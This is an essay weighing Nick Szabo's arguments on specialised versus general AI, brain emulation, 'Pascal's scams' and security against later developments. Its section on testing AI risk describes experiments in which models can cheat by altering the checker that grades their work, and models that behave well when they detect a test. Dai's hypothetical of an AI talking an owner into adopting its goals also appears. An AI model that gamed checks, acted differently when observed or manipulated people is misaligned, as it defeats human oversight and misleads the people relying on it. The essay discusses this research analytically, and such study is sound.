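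Szabo replied that by the time anyone built an AGI, specialised programs would already be far better at every particular task, including learning and choosing. Neither Smith's economics nor Hutter's mathematics supports this forecast. When readers pressed him, he said he was far more confident of it than of the opposing view, but that this "isn't anywhere close to saying that I am highly confident".

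The same exchange raised the question of why humans exist if specialists always win. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* credits a version of this objection to Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early digital money proposal. Evolution had a very long time to fill every niche with narrowly intelligent animals, yet people took over many of those niches. They also learned chemical engineering and programming, for which evolution had produced no specialists. Someone replied in the discussion that most animal intelligence is extremely specialised, and that human success may only show how much a little understanding and planning can achieve.

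The post also uses a simple model to show when a specialised machine would be better than a general one. It scores machines from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific intelligence and multiplies the three scores to measure power. A machine that scores 10 on all three has a power of 1,000, while one that scores 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500. If both cost the same to build, the specialised machine is the better choice.

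This result depends on whether builders can combine many specialist skills in one system without losing much of each. The post assumes that joining a social expert (100, 5, 5) to a spatial expert (5, 100, 5) gives only 21, 21 and 5, or a power of about 2,200. If the combined machine kept both talents in full, its power would be 50,000.

### From Go to the Riemann hypothesis

For most of the 2010s, general AI systems seemed to have no advantage over specialised ones. *Does generality pay?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel's observation that it was easier to build separate systems for individual Atari games than one system that played them all.

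Alexander (2019), in *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence*, described a future proposed by the Oxford researcher Eric Drexler, which is much like Szabo's. Just as people built cars, cranes and guns rather than one machine that could run, lift and fight like a human body, Drexler expected many superhuman services, each good at its own job. Alexander saw no reason for anyone to write a single AI that both translated languages and played Go. But he doubted that specialised programs could handle tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. People approach such tasks with common sense, which they get from knowing about thousands of other things.

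Evidence from language models supported Alexander's doubt. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 attempted many language tasks after seeing only a few examples of each. It scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a set of tests of language understanding. An older model trained specially for these tests scored 69.0, but the best specially trained model scored 89.0. Since then, companies have sold the same general models to programmers, lawyers and students, and in December 2025 Google announced that it was using its general model, Gemini, to improve Google Translate.

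The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six very hard problems for school students, allows a closer comparison. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. They solved four problems and scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. In 2025, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems in ordinary English and finished within the students' time limit of four and a half hours.

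The general models had some specialised help. DeepMind had given its model a collection of good mathematical solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems. Aristotle, a specialised system from the company Harmonic, also solved five of the 2025 problems, so the general models had matched the specialists but not surpassed them. In 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. According to NDTV, seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores.

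Research mathematics provides a more striking case. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reported that he had found it with Claude, Anthropic's family of general models, which customers use for programming and office work. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as he is quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The day after the release, following several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein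 also confirmed it with his own computer checks.

Nothing in Szabo's theory suggests that a general model would settle a problem that no specialised theorem prover had solved. But the proof also depended on a specialised program, Lean, which checked it. This is close to the general learner with specialised tools that Branwen described in 2011.

Ordinary language models now work this way too. In *Toolformer* (2023), Schick and colleagues at Meta trained a language model to call a calculator, a search engine and other programs when they would help. On arithmetic word problems it did better than GPT-3, which was more than twenty times larger but had no calculator. The calculator's advantage at arithmetic supports Szabo's argument, but he did not expect a general program to decide when to use it.

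Specialised models still lead in some fields. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, published in *Nature* in August 2026, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. The meteorologist Michael Lowry found that through 6 September its storm-track forecasts had beaten the US National Hurricane Center's official ones by up to 30% five days ahead. Weather forecasting suits specialised models for the reasons Szabo gave. Meteorologists have decades of measurements in a standard form, the task is always the same, and enough people need the forecasts to justify building a model.

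### Copying a brain

A general machine might also come from copying a human brain. Hanson expected people to scan brains and run them as software, which he called whole brain emulation. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thought this would never work. His *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* (2011) distinguishes emulating a computer from simulating a natural system. An emulator can behave exactly like an old games console, because the console's designers specified which details matter. Nobody designed the brain, so modellers have to guess what to leave out. Lee expected small errors in the model of each neuron to build up, as they do in a long-range weather forecast.

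Szabo linked to Lee's post and extended its argument. Engineers build computers in layers, such as circuits, machine instructions and programming languages, so that people can understand one layer without knowing all the others. Evolved systems do not have to be understandable. Szabo concluded: "No clean abstraction layers, no emulation." He added that even a successful copy would arrive long after specialised programs had become far more competitive.

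Hanson (2011) replied in *Signal Mappers Decouple* that brains differ from weather because they evolved to process signals. A signal processor works reliably only if most of its physical details don't affect its output. People can still think after a knock on the head, and can do most jobs on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with the chemicals neurons use to communicate. A copy of a brain would therefore need to reproduce only the signals and the way each type of cell transforms them. Hanson also mentioned the 200,000 people with artificial ears, which don't simulate a real ear in detail. He thought an inexact copy would be enough, since one that worked like a person on mild drugs could still replace most workers.

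Szabo thought artificial ears worked mainly because the brain adapts to them. Lee, in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, added that engineers had known how to turn sound into electrical signals for more than a century, whereas nobody knew how to build the functions of a brain. But a reader named Dan had already found a flaw in Lee's comparison of brains to weather. A model that can't predict next month's weather can still produce a realistic climate, and a simulated brain could likewise think like a person without predicting what any particular person would do.

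Lee also doubted that computers would be able to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein "within our lifetimes", even though biologists knew a great deal about how a chain of amino acids folds. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most of the proteins in a scientific contest with close to experimental accuracy. It learned from known structures instead of simulating the folding. This supports Hanson's view that a model can skip most of the physical detail, but AlphaFold is also a good example of Szabo's specialised algorithms.

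In *More on Modeling the Human Brain with Computers*, hony (2011) quotes Lee as saying that a software simulation of an insect brain would make him reconsider. Scientists have since come close. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Shiu and colleagues used it to build a working model, described in *Nature* the same year. Every neuron in the model follows the same simple rule, adding up incoming signals and firing when the total passes a threshold. When the researchers activated the neurons that sense sugar, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body that walked, groomed itself and fed, although separate software worked out the leg movements.

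Given Lee's view, it is surprising that such a crude rule works at all. But the connections in the fly model don't change, so it can't learn, and the model leaves out the hormones that Lee said would matter. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons, and nobody has mapped one in comparable detail. Lee thought that if strong AI ever came, engineers would first understand the brain at a high level and then rebuild its abilities with ordinary software techniques. Engineers have since reproduced many of those abilities in language models without having that understanding or copying a brain.

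## AI catastrophe, the burden of proof, and security

Szabo expected specialised programs to outperform any general AI, so warnings that such a machine might destroy humanity did not persuade him. A reader in the 2011 thread replied that an unfriendly Singularity could be so bad that even people who think it very improbable should worry. Szabo expanded his answer into "Pascal's Scams" the following year.

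### Pascal's scams

The name refers to Blaise Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Szabo thought versions with large but finite stakes now did more harm. His example is a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion, which has an expected value of $1 million. Someone indifferent to risk and delay should therefore be willing to put almost $1 million worth of effort into it. Readers objected that the billionth dollar is worth less to most people than the first. Szabo agreed that he should have mentioned this but said it made no difference to his argument.

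Szabo questioned the source of the 1 in 1,000 figure. Anyone can work out the odds of a lottery from the number of tickets, but the odds of a futuristic disaster are usually a guess based on poor evidence. He proposed three tests for telling a serious threat from a scam: people should be able to distinguish its odds from far smaller ones, such as 1 in a billion; try out remedies, at least in an accurate simulation; and improve the estimate through experiments or observations.

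In the LessWrong thread *Beware Pascal's Scams*, Szabo said that asteroids pass all three. Astronomers can predict their orbits well enough to calculate the odds of a collision, engineers can simulate ways to deflect an asteroid, and telescopes keep improving the data. In 2022, NASA tested deflection by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid, which changed its orbit. Another commenter noted that impacts large enough to have killed the dinosaurs happen about once every hundred million years, which is a one-in-a-million chance per century. Szabo therefore did not object to acting on tiny odds in itself.

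He could not easily have had one, either. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the chance of casting the deciding vote in an election with *n* voters is roughly *k*/*n*, where *k* is between 1 and 10. With more than ten million voters, this is less than one in a million. Anyone who ignored all chances that small could not vote in the hope of deciding the result.

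Szabo thought most warnings about the future failed his tests, including warnings about unknown diseases. One of the threats might be real, but nobody could pick it out from the "near-infinity" of threats people can imagine. The weakness in this reasoning is that general preparations can help against a threat nobody has identified yet. Nobody could have described the Covid-19 virus in 2012, but researchers had worked on mRNA vaccines for years before it appeared, and companies designed vaccines within weeks of seeing its genome.

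### What vague odds imply

*Probability* (2013), an entry on an investment blog, reproduces a passage from Szabo's post in which he argued for the first test. He borrowed the term "low-weight probabilities" from James Franklin for estimates that a little more evidence would change greatly. He argued that when evidence is poor, people usually can't tell a probability of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a billion.

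Suppose, in a variation that is not Szabo's, that the two figures in his example are equally likely to be right. The prize is then worth either $1 million or $1, and the average is $500,000.50, about half the higher value despite uncertainty by a factor of a million. If the higher figure has only a 1% chance of being right, the average falls to about $10,000. So vagueness alone is not enough to dismiss a risk, and a sceptic has to explain why the higher figure deserves so little weight.

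The philosopher Craig Duncan, in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, defends a similar view of the original wager. Alan Hájek had argued that people who assign God's existence a vague probability, over a range that includes zero, need not accept Pascal's conclusion. Duncan replies that they still face a choice under uncertainty about which probability to use, and that believing in God is the better choice in most such cases. Szabo's problem is easier because the stakes are finite, so a low enough probability can outweigh them.

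Szabo also claimed that new evidence is as likely to divide a poorly supported probability by some factor X as to multiply it by X. This can't be right for someone who reasons consistently. If X is 10, an equal chance of either would make the expected new probability (10 + 0.1)/2, or about five times the old one. Anyone who expected that should already have raised the estimate. For the average to stay the same, the chance *q* of an upward move has to satisfy

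*q*X + (1 − *q*)/X = 1

which gives *q* = 1/(X + 1). With X = 10, the evidence should raise the probability once in eleven times and lower it the other ten. This calculation is not Szabo's either, but it partly supports him, since most alarming possibilities with poor evidence will look less likely on investigation. It gives no reason to ignore them beforehand, however, because the rare upward moves exactly balance the frequent downward ones.

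Szabo added that human imagination and bias make a downward revision of the estimated odds even more likely, and this is his better argument. Suppose people imagine a thousand disasters, each with true odds of one in a million, and their guesses are often wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction. The disasters that attract a movement and donors will mostly be those with guesses near one in a thousand. The published estimates will then be much too high, even if everyone involved is honest.

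In 2011 he made the more sweeping claim that, because people can invent endless disasters, their average probability is practically zero. But any one of them could be much more likely than the average, and the chance of an AI catastrophe is the combined chance of all the ways it could happen. Szabo himself mentioned a near-infinity of ways a "robot apocalypse" could play out. If there were a thousand mutually exclusive ways, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance, the total would be 10%.

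### Who has to prove what

Szabo concluded that the burden of proof lies with the people asking for money, and that sceptics need not pay to prevent every "quasi-plausible" catastrophe they cannot refute. A commenter in the 2012 thread called this a terrible misrepresentation of the Singularity Institute. The commenter said that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had explicitly rejected appeals to tiny probabilities and argued that the risk was "quite probable". If the commenter was right, the institute's argument was not a Pascal's wager, though its estimate of the odds could still be wrong.

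This answers the charge against the institute better than it helps a potential donor. Another reader pointed out that a listener need not accept a high probability just because someone argues for it. A listener who still thinks the risk is tiny is in the position Szabo described. And a donation does good only if it makes a catastrophe less likely. Critics in the thread doubted that a small group with few technical achievements could do this, even if the danger was real. One defender replied that, unlike perpetual motion, the problem was not known to be hopeless.

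The commenter who brought up the rate of asteroid impacts suggested a more useful standard. Preventing extinction is worth the same whatever the cause, so AI work has to reduce the risk more per dollar than work on asteroids, nuclear weapons or biosecurity, not merely have "some nonzero chance" of success. Those who want money still bear the burden of proof, but they can meet it with modest evidence if it is better than the evidence for the alternatives.

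Another reader saw no convincing reason to ignore threats that fail Szabo's tests. This reader considered Pascal's wager an unsolved problem and would divide resources between studying it, backing the most promising wager, and ordinary priorities, but admitted having no good argument for that division.

Sceptics can also invent numbers. *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, a later LessWrong post, says that the physicist Enrico Fermi put nuclear energy fifty years away, if it was possible at all, about two years before he oversaw the first reactor. The post suggests that Fermi made the figure up, and that he could just as easily have made up a smaller probability if someone had urged him to multiply small probabilities by large stakes. Placing the burden of proof on the other side means that it must argue first, but doesn't make a sceptic's guess any better supported.

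### AI risk on Szabo's tests

Szabo complained in 2012 that people who warned of futuristic threats usually failed to propose experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. There was little to experiment on at the time, but researchers can now test commercial models for misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

In a typical experiment, researchers give a model a task and a chance to cheat, for example by altering the program that checks its work. They run the task many times and count how often the model cheats. They can then change one detail, such as telling the model that cheating would harm someone, and count again.

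Szabo's third test requires this sort of observation, which replaces a guess about how machines might behave with a measured rate, at least for one model in one situation. The result on the second test is less clear. Developers can retrain a model and repeat the experiment to see whether it cheats less, but a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere, a problem astronomers don't have when they track asteroids.

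AI risk still largely fails the first test. If a model never misbehaves in 3,000 independent trials, researchers can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such trials. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in a billion, they would need about three billion trials. Even then the result would apply only to the model tested, in the situations tested, and the catastrophe people fear would probably come from a more capable model.

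Poor evidence now counts against claims that AI is safe as well as claims that it is dangerous. In 2011, a small charity was asking for donations based on a hypothetical machine, and it was reasonable to ask the charity for proof. Today companies ask investors and the public to accept powerful systems as safe, and by Szabo's rule they also have to show why those systems are safe.

Szabo's practical advice has held up better than his dismissal of the threat. He thought that anyone who couldn't make current algorithms "friendly" was unlikely to succeed with future ones, and he urged people to demonstrate solutions to problems they could observe. Research on misbehaviour in existing models fits that advice, though the researchers often share the fears he rejected.

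### Displacement and ownership

Szabo did expect machines to take over people's jobs. He wrote that the robot apocalypse was "arriving one algorithm at a time". He thought that once specialised software did almost all the intellectual work, people would mostly entertain and comfort each other. He gave sports and nail salons as examples of work for which customers want a human.

Emile, the reader who had questioned Szabo's account of general intelligence, thought this sounded like what happened to horses after engines arrived. Szabo replied that horses had suffered because they owned nothing. He said people could own shares in the companies that ran the machines and live on the returns, as heirs with trust funds do. Those without shares would work for the owners, polishing their nails or playing sports for them, until they had saved enough to buy some.

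That could take most of a working life. Someone who saves $10,000 a year and earns a 4% return needs about 41 years to accumulate $1 million, which would then pay $40,000 a year. The wages would also depend on how much the owners chose to spend on human company. Secure property protects people who already have shares much more than it helps those who don't.

Szabo identified a different "wild card", computer security. His argument assumed that owners would keep control of their machines, but some had already lost control through poor security. He decided that this was the real issue and that questions about AGI and its goals were too vague to be useful.

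### Cryptography and one-way functions

Szabo hoped that protection against malware could be as strong as symmetric-key cryptography, in which the same secret key encrypts and decrypts a message. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. A computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all. If no shortcut exists, a more intelligent attacker has no advantage. Szabo wanted all property to be that secure, so it wouldn't matter how smart hostile software was or what goals it had.

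Szabo made his claim conditional on the existence of one-way functions. A function is one-way if a computer can calculate it quickly but, given the output for a random input, no fast program has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate. It is easy to work out on paper that 1,009 × 1,013 = 1,022,117, but recovering the two primes from the product takes much longer, and the gap widens rapidly as the primes grow. A large quantum computer could close this gap, so Szabo's claim that no computer, "classical or quantum", could break the encryption requires functions that also resist quantum computers.

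Cryptographers have proved that any one-way function can be used to build a secure symmetric cipher, but nobody has proved that a one-way function exists. A proof would settle P versus NP, the open question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Finding an input that produces a given output is such a problem, because a computer can check a proposed input by running the function forwards. If every such problem had a fast solution, no function would be one-way. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate without first sharing a secret, needs further assumptions, and Szabo qualified it with a separate "if".

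A successful attack on one cipher would give people less reason to rely on other candidate one-way functions, though it would not show that one-way functions don't exist. People trust a cipher mainly because skilled attackers have failed to break it for years, and that record is weaker evidence of security if machines can find attacks that people missed. Szabo was right that intelligence can't defeat a function that is truly one-way, but it may help an attacker discover that a function in everyday use was never one-way.

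### Security without goals

Wei Dai (2012) answered Szabo's proposal in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* Dai, whose background was much like Szabo's, had once agreed with him. After reading Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, he started writing Crypto++, a free cryptography library, partly to help defend against hostile superintelligences like the one in the book. He later changed his mind for two reasons.

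One was that defenders seemed to be losing everywhere except in cryptography. Szabo had supported his hope for "virus-safe computing" with a link to a 2004 report about Windows XP, and eight years later malware still easily infected the latest systems. Even OpenSSH and OpenSSL, programs written specifically for security, had contained flaws that let attackers in, and even a perfect cipher gives no protection if the program running it leaks the key.

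The record since then mostly supports Dai. In 2024, researchers and companies reported tens of thousands of new software flaws. That count shows how far ordinary software is from the security of a good cipher. It doesn't by itself mean that computers have become less safe, because defenders can fix the flaws they find.

Dai's other objection is harder to meet with better engineering. Suppose an AI uses a convincing but false philosophical argument to persuade the owner of an impregnable fortress to give up their goals and adopt the AI's. Nobody has broken in, yet it is odd to call the owner's property secure. The AI might do the same to a robot servant, which would still believe it served its owner. Dai thought nobody could define "subverted" in such cases without referring to goals, and that solving security in full was therefore almost the same problem as Friendly AI.

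Szabo replied that he now ranked computer security, along with law, as one of the two most important subjects to study. He repeated that "AGI" and "friendliness" were hopelessly vague. He said that computer goals were worth studying only in actual algorithms or mathematically defined classes of algorithms, and suggested starting with postconditions.

A postcondition is a statement that must be true when a program finishes. For a program that sorts a list, the postcondition might be that the output is in ascending order and contains exactly the same items as the input. Szabo imagined a world in which other software ignored the output of any program that had violated its postconditions. Engineers can go further and prove that a program always meets its specification. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues did this for seL4, the small core of an operating system, with a computer-checked proof.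 Such work could take much less effort with AI that writes long formal proofs, and that possibility gives Szabo's programme better prospects than Dai could have seen in 2012.

However, somebody has to write the specification, and "the adviser has not manipulated its client" is harder to express in code than "the list is in order." Postconditions give goals a precise meaning in simple cases, but they don't solve the problem that Dai's fortress illustrates.

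Szabo put more weight on law. He argued that no philosophy invented from scratch could compete with it, because millions of people at least as smart as Yudkowsky had developed it over more than a thousand years and tested it daily on real people with different values. He was applying Hayek's view of markets to legal rules, which on this account contain more knowledge than any single designer has.

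A commenter who was a lawyer disagreed, arguing that individuals enforce the law and that many of them, such as police officers, care little about the abstract principles that would matter for AI. Legislators act as "backdoors", because Congress can override almost any judge-made rule by passing a statute. Most lawyers never deal with the questions Szabo had in mind, and a contract litigator may go a whole career without considering which promises the law ought to enforce.

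Another commenter agreed that contracts and property rights help create wealth but pointed out that financial firms often outmanoeuvre their regulators. The commenter added that law depends on the loyalty of the people who enforce it and restrains the weak more easily than the strong. The commenter therefore considered civilian control of the military a closer analogy to controlling powerful machines, and credited that control more to changes in ideology and technology than to law. Szabo disputed the commenter's figures on the number of lawyers and then left the discussion, complaining that people were reading his posts carelessly.

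The analogy exposes a gap in his proposal, because courts can protect shareholders from machines only if somebody can enforce a judgment against the machines. The commenter thought that even superhuman systems with alien aims would be manageable if enforcement were easy, but that nothing guaranteed it would be.
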